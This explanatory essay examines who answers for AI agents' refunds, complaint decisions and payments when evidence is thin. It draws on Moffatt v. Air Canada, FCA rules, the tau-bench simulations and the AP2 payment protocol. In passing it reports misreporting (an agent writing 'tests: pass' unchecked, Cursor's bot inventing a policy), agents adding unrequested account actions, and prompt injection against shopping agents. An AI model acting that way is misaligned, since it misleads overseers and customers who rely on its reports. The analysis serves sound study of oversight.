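# Answering for an AI agent's outcome without the evidence to judge it

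## What it means to answer for an outcome without evidence

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions, such as issuing a refund, through software tools. Firms use agents to settle complaints, make payments and close compliance alerts. A named person or the firm itself still has to answer for the result, sometimes without being able to tell whether it was right.

In an invented case, a customer writes to an online shop that a £180 coffee machine arrived cracked, and attaches a photograph. The shop's AI agent reads the message, looks up the order, refunds £180 to the customer's card and closes the complaint. It leaves two lines for the manager of the complaints desk: "Item damaged on arrival, photo checked. Refunded in full under returns policy." A month later, the finance director asks the manager whether the shop should have paid.

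Responsibility, accountability and liability are often used as synonyms, but they mean different things here. Responsibility is the duty to see that an outcome is right, and the manager has it because she runs the complaints desk. Accountability is having to explain an outcome to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may fall on the shop alone. Evidence is information that lets a person judge whether an action was authorised, correctly carried out and justified by the facts. For the refund, it would show whether the agent had permission to pay £180 without asking anyone, whether the right sum reached the right card only once, and whether the machine really was cracked when it arrived. The manager has only two lines of text, so she faces an accountability gap, meaning that she must answer for the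 agent's outcome without enough evidence to evaluate it.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost anything they admire in an institution, so the word needs a stricter definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. In the refund case, the manager is the actor and the finance director is the forum, though an ombudsman or a judge might later become the forum instead.

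The actor first informs the forum about what she did. The forum then questions her, and may challenge both the adequacy of her information and her conduct, before it judges. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. He also insists that accountability is retrospective, so the evidence must still exist when somebody asks for it.

On this definition transparency is not enough, since publishing documents does not oblige anyone to examine them. The opposite problem matters more for the manager, who may face a forum with full power to question her but have no evidence to give it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who puts "establishing facts" first in his list of what accountability involves. Had a human clerk made the refund, the manager could have asked what the photograph showed, and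 the clerk, with a job at stake, would have had reason to answer carefully. Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. An AI agent does not fit because, although it can generate an explanation on request, it faces no consequences for a bad one in the sense that a clerk does. The manager could test a clerk's account before passing it on, but with the agent she is the first person in the chain who can answer for the refund, and she did not see it being made.

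### The responsibility gap is a different problem

A better-known puzzle is the responsibility gap, a situation in which we can fairly hold nobody responsible for what a machine did. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create such situations. We usually hold the operator responsible because she has control of the machine. The manual tells her how it will behave, so she can use it as she decides. If the machine departs from the manual, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead. But when a machine goes on learning in use, neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this.

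In the refund case, the shop's organisation chart names the manager as the responsible person, but she, or anyone who questions her, may not be able to tell a good refund from a bad one. Matthias worries about predicting outcomes, while the manager's problem is evaluating them afterwards. She may have no idea which complaints the agent will settle tomorrow and still be able to check any one of them in a few minutes, if she has the photograph and the courier's report.

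Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, Matthias dismisses in a footnote the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He argues that the system is meant for places that have no such expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine could have one. He seems not to have expected that an organisation might still have someone assume responsibility but let the verification lapse.

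*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes this situation in software teams where people approve code that agents have produced. It summarises the problem as "Formal authority persists while epistemic capacity does not." The reviewer's name still goes on the approval, but she lacks the time, attention or access to understand what she approves. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that nobody can meaningfully attribute responsibility for such a decision. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe the failures of agents as "everyone's and no one's". Both descriptions conflate who has to answer with whether that person is able to. The finance director will question the manager even if the manager is in no position to answer. Medsker and Virmani themselves point out that people defined the agent's permissions and authorised its deployment, and that calling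 a system "autonomous" draws attention away from those choices.

### Blame and the knowledge condition

Whether the manager deserves blame is a separate question. Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility: the person must have acted freely (the control condition) and must have been aware of what she was doing (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition). *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John did not know what he was doing, so it seems wrong to blame him, at least until we learn why he did not know.

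The manager meets the version of the condition that best fits her case if she was aware of the relevant facts, or if she should and could have been, given the available evidence, the opportunity to process it and her abilities. Leaving a log unread when she had time to read it therefore counts against her, but she appears to be excused if the log never existed.

The manager's lack of evidence may not excuse her if she caused it. The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) called an act or omission by which a person causes her own ignorance a "benighting act". John might have thrown away the fitness centre's instruction booklet without reading it. The manager might have stopped storing customers' photographs to save money, or chosen an agent whose logs only the vendor can open. If so, she has to answer for her lack of evidence and cannot use it as a defence.

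Philosophers known as volitionists think this reply proves less than it seems to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, blame for an ordinary act requires awareness, so blame for a benighting act must require it too. John is at fault for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he ought not to. If he did not know, we must look for an earlier fault behind that ignorance, and keep going back until we find someone who knowingly did wrong. Such people are probably rare, so most ignorant wrongdoers would have an excuse. Most philosophers take this result as a sign that the argument is wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick holds that we can stop at a vice, such as laziness or incuriosity, that kept a person from learning what others could reasonably expect him to learn. Neil Levy answers that we cannot reasonably expect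 this of someone who does not see the vice as a vice. Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) describes a rival to volitionism on which ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

In one respect the manager is an easier case than John, because she can see from the two lines in front of her that she lacks the evidence to judge the outcome, while he is unaware of his ignorance. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who is unsure whether an action is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if the uncertainty isn't their fault. If he is right, a manager who lets the agent keep issuing refunds, knowing that she cannot check them, takes on some blame even though someone else bought the system. How much must depend on whether she had the power to stop it. The executive who signed the vendor's contract could perhaps stop it, but may never hear about the coffee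 machine.

### Moral crumple zones

People can also blame whoever was closest to the failure, regardless of what that person knew or controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human operator's expense.

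In one of her cases, the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators lacked evidence they needed. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automated system received a reading of the water level, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

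The manager could become a crumple zone in this way, but an accountability gap is a different problem. Elish's concept is about control. She says that the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had enough information to react, but that the system left them badly placed to act on it. The manager may have the opposite problem, because she can switch the agent off but can't tell whether she should.

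People who lack evidence are not always blamed for the outcome. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Technicians had only the patients' reports of pain to go on, less than the operators at Three Mile Island had, yet blame went to the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, so her cases do not settle how a court would treat the manager. They do suggest that blame depends a good deal on whether evidence comes to light before or after people have made up their minds.

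### Five ways the evidence can be missing

"No evidence" covers several situations with different causes, and the manager could be in any of five.

Perhaps nobody recorded the evidence. A log is a time-ordered record of what an agent read, which tools it called and what changed. Suppose the shop's log contains the order and the payment, but the agent viewed the photograph through a link that expired after a week. A month later, the manager cannot recover what the photograph showed. Gaps like this can be hard to notice. Du and Chen (2026), who design audit records for groups of agents and robots in *Audita*, observe that logs built for debugging do not establish whether any entries are missing. Their own design assumes that all influence passes through the recorded channel. If a colleague had told the agent in an unlogged chat to be generous that week, an auditor would see the generous refund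 but not the reason for it.

Sometimes the record exists but someone else holds it. The courier has a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep, and the agent's vendor keeps the full log under a contract that gives the shop no copy. The manager might get an answer through a telephone call or a court order. But the holder may have a stake in the matter. For example, the courier may have to pay for the machine if it broke in the van.

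A manager may instead have all the evidence but no time to read it. If she reviewed 200 refunds a day and did nothing else for eight hours, she would have under two and a half minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates: G, the number of decisions needing approval in a given time, and H, the number a person can meaningfully verify in that time. While G is no greater than H, she can examine every case. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, which varies with the complexity of the decisions, the reviewer's expertise and her tools, she no longer has time to understand each case and relies on substitutes such as a green tick. Better tools raise the threshold, but a firm can still cross it by adding agents. Fuller logging, the obvious remedy for a lost photograph, gives her more to read. An approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects its next action,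 does not help by itself, because the system stores the same approval whether or not she read the file.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, without data, and they limit it to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Their least secure claim is that verification fails all at once at the threshold, in a "phase transition". A manager short of time could still read one refund in twenty properly and approve the rest unread, which would be poor verification but would still catch some errors. Experiments are needed to measure how much reviewers miss in practice.

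In the fourth situation, the only source is the agent. The agent's own account is its summary or explanation of what it did. An independent record comes from a system the agent cannot write to or alter, such as the bank's. "Photo checked" is part of the agent's own account. It may well be true, but the agent could have written it without opening the photograph. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a software version in which a program accepts an agent's work if the text contains "tests: pass", which the agent can write whether or not it ran any tests. Protecting the account from tampering does not show that it is true. Du and Chen have every agent sign its messages cryptographically, but they state that a signature establishes authorship, so even malicious content passes the check if its author used a valid key. With a signed message, the manager would know for certain that the agent wrote "photo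 checked", but not whether it had checked the photograph.

Finally, the evidence may show what happened but not whether it was right. Suppose the records are complete, independent and short. The bank's entry shows one payment of £180 to the customer's card, and the log shows that the agent opened both the photograph and the returns policy. Deciding whether the shop owed the money also requires a standard to judge the payment by. Du and Chen's audit reports duty and breach separately from causation and harm, and it finds a breach only where someone has registered the duty beforehand. If the policy does not make clear whether a hairline crack in the drip tray counts as damage, more logging will not settle the question. The manager could try reperformance, which means doing the work again from the source documents to see whether the same result follows. She would learn whether the agent applied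 the policy to the photograph as she would have done, but not whether the courier or the customer dropped the machine, because the photograph would look the same in either case.

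## Customer complaints and the Air Canada chatbot case

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, considered whether Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Less than C$1,000 was at stake, but the tribunal explained in writing what each side could and could not prove.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline reduces after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that the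 policy did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within a week. He was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023, but Air Canada would not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The case is now famous for the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which is tribunal member Christopher Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument. He wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting this, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

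Moffatt was in effect alleging negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show it was more likely than not that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

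### What each side could show

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, produced a screenshot of the chatbot's reply and the emails, in one of which an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada produced a screenshot of part of the webpage. It gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about its chatbot, so Rivers had to rely on a general description of chatbots. He concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada may have tested it thoroughly, but he had no evidence that it had.

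A customer can crop or alter a screenshot, and comparing this one with the airline's own log of the conversation could have shown whether it was accurate. Rivers mentions no such log, and he didn't need one because the employee had already conceded the wording by email.

Air Canada's other arguments also failed for lack of evidence. It relied on the terms of its tariff (the contract of carriage) but did not supply the relevant part. It claimed credit for a C$200 coupon but could not show that Moffatt had accepted it. According to Moffatt, an employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. Air Canada denied everything in general terms and offered no other figure. Rivers accepted C$380 after drawing an adverse inference, meaning that he assumed the airline had held back evidence because it would not have helped its case.

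Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Because he set out the figures behind the damages, anyone can redo the arithmetic in a couple of minutes, which would be impossible with only the total. Two of his sums are wrong. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which makes C$1,640.36, but the decision has C$1,630.36. The items in the reduced outbound fare add up to C$464.23, but the decision has C$474.23. Both errors reduced Moffatt's damages, which should have been C$670.88 on Rivers's own figures.

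### One complaint, step by step

Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, and employees handled the refund. Firms can now buy software that does both. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes an AI agent that handles a whole request without a human. The agent works out what the customer wants, gathers evidence, evaluates the policy, carries out the action and confirms the result with the customer. Intercom, which sells such an agent called Fin, adds that the actions must be auditable. An agent like this might have paid Moffatt under the wrong rule or refused under the right one, and perhaps no employee would have noticed that the airline had published both rules.

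The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* offer a standard for judging how an agent handles complaints. They require a financial firm to investigate a complaint "competently, diligently and impartially", obtaining additional information as necessary. The firm must assess fairly, consistently and promptly whether to uphold the complaint and what redress to offer, and then explain its decision. These duties fall on the firm, so it still has them when it hands the work to an agent.

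Suppose a bank charges a customer £84 in fees for using her card abroad, after an adviser told her by phone that her account had no such fees. She complains, and the bank's AI agent rejects the complaint. She takes it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and the bank's head of complaints has to defend the rejection.

The agent began by reading the complaint, which is easy to misread. The customer accepts that the account terms allow the fees but complains that the adviser misled her. If the agent recorded "customer queries foreign fees", it investigated the wrong question, even though the rest of the file may look faultless. The head of complaints therefore needs to see the original message alongside the agent's version of it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned, in a since-archived statement on bank chatbots, that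 they may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right. The original message can also contain false information. In its response to the FCA's Mills Review of AI, the Financial Ombudsman Service reported that firms are receiving lengthy complaints containing AI hallucinations (false content generated by a model).

She needs the policy document itself, in the version in force when the bank charged the fees, and a list of what else the agent opened. The account terms may support the refusal, but the bank may have a separate procedure for cases where its staff misinform a customer. If the agent never opened that procedure, she could not tell from a summary that cites the terms correctly.

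The facts depend on one telephone call. The bank must obtain additional information where necessary, so a person or the agent should have looked for the recording. The head of complaints needs either the recording or a log showing that the agent searched for it and found none. The agent's own account of the search is not enough, as with "photo checked" in the refund case. An agent can also believe a customer too readily. In simulated banking conversations in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents credited the money without checking, although the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review.

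If the agent had paid, the bank's ledger would show how much went to which account, and the head of complaints would only need to add the agent's spending limit and the reason for the payment. A refusal moves no money, so the ledger has no entry and the agent's stated reasons may be the only evidence. In either case, she needs a list of every change the agent made to the account. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from the company behind the same simulations, reports that many models take the right actions and then add others the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card.

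The reply must be fair, clear and not misleading. She needs the exact text the customer received, because a few sentences from the chatbot decided Moffatt's case. She also has to compare the reasons it gives with the file, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation that had no part in the decision.

Finally, the agent closed the file. The FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule* requires firms to keep a record of each complaint and the measures taken to resolve it, in most cases for three years. An entry such as "refused, fees correctly applied" might satisfy the rule's wording, but it would not help the bank show that it investigated competently. If the bank deletes call recordings after a year, it will still have the record but not the evidence for it. The ombudsman can ask for that evidence, and under FCA guidance updated in March 2026, complying with such requests is part of a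 firm's duty to co-operate.

### Closed tickets and customers who give up

Firms often judge support agents by how many conversations they resolve. Intercom counts a conversation with its agent, Fin, as resolved when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, which can be as little as typing "Ok thanks", or leaves without asking for more help. On the company's user forum, a user called bosbeest objected in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that conversations counted as resolved even when an employee had stepped in afterwards, and asked why staff would write to a customer in the same chat if not to solve the problem. Intercom replied that a follow-up message from an employee does not stop it from billing the conversation as resolved. This is a billing rule, and Intercom does not present it as a test of whether the answer was right, so a manager would be wrong to read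 the resolution rate as an accuracy rate.

A case from April 2025 shows how a false answer could pass as a resolved query. Users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that they were logged out whenever they switched devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Sam was a bot, and it had invented the policy to explain what was probably a software fault.

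A customer who believed Sam's answer had no reason to write again, so a definition like Intercom's would have counted the conversation as resolved. Customers could see the logouts, but only Anysphere could confirm whether the policy was real. The error became public after a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell then acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug.

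Wrong decisions on money are harder to spot because few cause a public dispute. A customer the bank pays by mistake does not complain, and one it wrongly refuses may protest or may decide that £84 is not worth the trouble. Moffatt waited fifteen months for a decision over a few hundred dollars, and had kept the screenshot. Other passengers may have read the same advice and given up, and the tribunal would have no record of them.

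A firm therefore cannot tell from appeals alone how many complaints its agent wrongly refused. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 complaints, 200 of them wrongly, and 5% of the wrongly refused customers go to the ombudsman, along with 20 customers whose complaints were rightly refused. If the ombudsman decides every case correctly, it upholds 10 of the 30 complaints. The result would be the same if the agent had wrongly refused only 50 complaints but 20% of those customers had gone to the ombudsman. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 27% of the complaints it resolved in the third quarter of 2025/26, but that figure covers only customers who persisted and does not separate decisions by AI agents from decisions by staff.

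### How often agents follow the policy

Simulations avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become a standard test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, reads a policy and calls tools that change a database of orders or flight bookings. Each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. The agent passes if the final database matches that outcome and its messages contain the information the customer needed.

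An agent can pass without following the policy throughout. Yao and colleagues note that it could issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database in the right state.

An agent that handles thousands of similar complaints needs to be right every time, so the paper also proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The tester then averages this over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts out of eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

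Comparing the two figures shows how failures are spread across tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. A firm would much prefer the second agent, because it could send the difficult kinds of complaint to a person if it knew which they were.

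In 2024 the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. Sierra says leading models now routinely exceed 80% on a first attempt in these areas. They do much worse on the banking test that Shi and colleagues added in March 2026, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. A task requires 18.6 of these documents on average. The best model at launch passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a first attempt. Even when the testers gave the models exactly the right documents, the best score was just under 40%.

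In a later test by Sierra, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts (pass^4). If every task had been equally hard, a 37.4% success rate would give a pass^4 of about 2%, so the model must complete some tasks dependably and fail others almost every time. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test under different conditions, with 51.3%.

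These scores are a rough guide to how agents would perform with real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that customers played by language models are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. The banking tasks are also deliberately complicated, and a bank's ordinary complaints may be easier. A consistent agent can also be wrong, for example if it refuses every customer on the same mistaken ground. In results from Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that got 32.1% of tasks right scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while one that got 78.5% right scored 0.50.

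The answer keys have been wrong as well. Princeton kept only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and dropped the others for faults such as ambiguous instructions, incorrect keys, and keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the revised original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer. The people who wrote the keys made mistakes even though they had the policy and the whole database, and the head of complaints has no answer key.

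## Payments made by an AI agent

When an AI agent buys something with a customer's card, the customer, the company that provides the agent, the seller and the card issuer may all have to answer for the payment, although each saw only part of it. Payment companies are trying to supply the missing evidence with records that the parties sign cryptographically during the purchase. These records can show that the customer permitted a payment, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent chose well.

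### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

Suppose a customer tells her shopping agent to buy women's running shoes, size 9, for under $200. While she is at work, the agent compares several shops and buys a $199 pair with her debit card. The shoes turn out to be limited-edition gold sneakers that she can't run in, and she tells the bank that issued the card that they are not what she asked for. The sneakers, their price and the $200 limit come from a sample transaction in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, and the other details are invented.

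The customer answers for her instruction. She knows what she meant but did not see the search. The agent's provider answers for how the agent understood her and for its choice of shoe and shop. The provider is probably the only party that could have kept a record of the conversation, the search results and the shoes the agent passed over. The seller answers for describing the shoe accurately, charging the price it quoted and delivering the right pair. It sees the order but may not know that an agent placed it.

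The bank has to decide whether to refund the customer, but it never saw the instruction in dispute. In an ordinary card payment, it sees the amount, the seller and the time, but usually not which shoe she bought.

### What the signed mandates record

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases made by AI agents, in September 2025. In April 2026 it contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that writes authentication standards. AP2 relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the signed file.

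The first version of AP2 had three signed records, which *Agents of Commerce* describes as an intent mandate for the customer's rules, a cart mandate for the basket and a payment mandate. The current version, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, but each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the customer's limits before anyone has filled a basket, so it serves the same purpose as the old intent mandate. A closed mandate covers one basket or payment.

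In the shoe case, the agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, shows them to the customer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The agent then fills a basket, and the seller signs a file listing the shoe, the price and the terms. The agent signs both closed mandates with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a short code computed from the seller's file, called a hash, which ties the payment to that basket.

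A credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the card details, checks the payment against the $200 limit and releases a payment token that replaces the card number. The seller checks the basket against the list of permitted shoes and shops. In AP2's sample transaction, the open mandates last an hour, and the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after they begin.

| Record | Who signs it | What it binds | Who checks it |
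|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The customer, or the agent's provider for her | Permitted items, quantities and sellers, and the agent's key | Seller |
| Open payment mandate | The customer, or the agent's provider for her | Limits such as the maximum amount and permitted payees, and the agent's key | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Checkout file | Seller | Items, price and terms | Seller, against the closed checkout mandate |
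| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | One checkout file | Seller |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | One amount, payee and card for that checkout | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

If the customer is present at the checkout, she approves the closed mandates herself and needs no open ones. Whether or not she is present, the seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

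AP2 thus gives the bank much of the evidence it lacked, but three features of the design limit what that evidence can prove. The agent writes the mandates. If it took "running shoes" to mean any sneaker, its list of permitted shoes contains that mistake. The customer's own words appear nowhere in the record, partly because the designers wanted to keep her conversations private. Unlike the customer in the complaint about foreign card fees, she can catch the misreading on the approval screen, although she may miss it.

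The signature may also not be the customer's own, because AP2 allows the agent's provider to obtain her consent on the provider's screen and sign with the provider's key. The sample mandates carry the key label "agent-provider-key-1". The provider must keep that key away from the agent, so the record can be independent of the agent, but in a dispute over what the customer approved, the provider would be relying on a record it had made itself.

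The bank does not automatically have all the mandates and receipts. The shopping agent handles both mandates and receives both receipts, but the other parties get only the records they need. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which connects AP2 to a wider standard for online orders, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The seller receives the checkout mandate, while the credential provider and the card network receive the payment mandate. This protects the customer's privacy, but the bank may see a payment mandate for $199 that doesn't mention a gold sneaker.

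To link the two sets of records in a dispute, someone must obtain both, recompute the hash of the seller's file and check that the mandates and receipts match. AP2 describes these steps but doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a bank would retrieve them. The bank may have to ask the seller or the agent's provider for them, and either could lose money if the customer wins.

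Mastercard and Visa have related schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens for use by registered agents. Its Verifiable Intent framework, which the FIDO Alliance says Mastercard developed with Google and made compatible with AP2, is mainly about permission and lets customers authorise and control what an agent does. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also gives agents tokens and lets customers set spending limits. Its Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly about identity. The agent signs its messages to a shop so that the shop can tell a recognised agent from a hostile bot. The schemes may converge, since members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO group that is writing common payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Knowing which agent acted and what it was allowed to do doesn't explain why it chose one product over another.

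### Three disputes

Suppose a thief stole the customer's card details and bought the sneakers. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the credential provider may release a payment token only after verifying a final mandate, which ties the token to one transaction. A thief who copied the token could do little with it elsewhere. Without the right keys, he could not produce valid mandates for a new purchase, and the bank could see they were missing. But if he had her unlocked phone and got past the approval screen, every check would succeed. A valid signature shows that somebody used the key, which is usually good evidence that the customer did.

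Signatures work best when the agent exceeds its limit. If it tries to pay $230, the closed payment mandate is for 23,000 cents, but the open one allows only 20,000. The credential provider's software has to compare the two and refuse the payment. If it doesn't, anyone who later holds both mandates can find the error in seconds and see which firm should have caught it.

A breach spread over two payments is harder to find, because a bank that examined either payment alone would find nothing wrong. The agent might use the same open mandate to buy a $199 pair from each of two permitted shops. Each purchase is within the $200 limit, but the customer has spent $398. AP2 forbids an agent to sign an overlapping purchase until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one was rejected, but the shopping agent's own software is responsible for following this rule. Credential providers, networks and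 processors are allowed to reject the second purchase but don't have to.

In the original case, the agent stayed within its limits but chose badly. Every signature is valid, the $199 price is under the $200 limit, and the gold sneaker is on the approved list. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a webpage redirects an agent that reads it, and they concede that an agent may make poor purchases. They rely on the limits to cap the damage. The customer can lose no more than $200 on this purchase, but the limits do not help her show that the agent chose the wrong shoe.

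The standard limits cover things like items, sellers, amounts and dates. Developers can add others, but each needs a test that software can apply, and "comfortable over ten miles" would be hard to write as one. To judge the choice, someone would need the original conversation, the search results from that day and the agent's reasons for its ranking, including whether a shop had paid for a better position. The mandates contain none of this. The signatures prove that the agent had authority and that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the choice was sound. They may also weaken the customer's case, because the approved list makes it look as if she picked the sneaker herself.

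### Who bears the loss

AP2 provides evidence to help payment networks settle liability, but does not determine who pays. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The law limits how much the consumer can lose on such a transfer if they report it in time, and requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised.

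Under an exception in the definition, if a consumer gives someone her "access device", such as her card or code, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them. According to the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission she gave him to use the card.

The theft is therefore much easier to decide than the $230 payment, because the customer gave the thief nothing. If the law treats the agent like the co-worker, the customer bears the whole loss, even though the mandates prove that the agent exceeded its limit. Better evidence would have established the facts, but it would not have gotten her money back from the bank.

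Whether the comparison holds is unsettled. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the relevant person is the agent's provider and that the customer gave it access, or that the agent is only a tool and she initiated the payment herself. She could reply that she handed over only a token restricted to $200, not her card, and so gave nobody the means to spend more. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device by fraud or robbery, but an attacker who uses prompt injection may trick the agent into using the device without ever obtaining it.

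Under regulation 75 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, her payment provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded, entered in the accounts and unaffected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service. A record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A bank with a full set of valid mandates would have strong evidence of authentication, but it might still have to show that the customer consented, especially if the agent's provider signed for her.

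Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. It is unclear whether approving an open mandate counts as consent to whatever purchase the agent later makes within it. The natural reading is perhaps that it does, because otherwise nobody could use an agent while away from the screen. If so, a payment outside the mandate would lack consent, and the UK customer would have a better claim over the $230 than the American one appears to have.

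Neither country's rules on unauthorised payments help much with the badly chosen shoe, because the customer authorised the agent to buy it. Her complaint is against the agent's provider, whose contract may exclude such claims. A right to return the goods would be more useful. UK consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody would need to establish why the agent chose the shoe. The right does not extend to leisure services on a fixed date, so it probably would not cover one of AP2's examples, in which an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale.

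### Pilots and the FCA's planned framework

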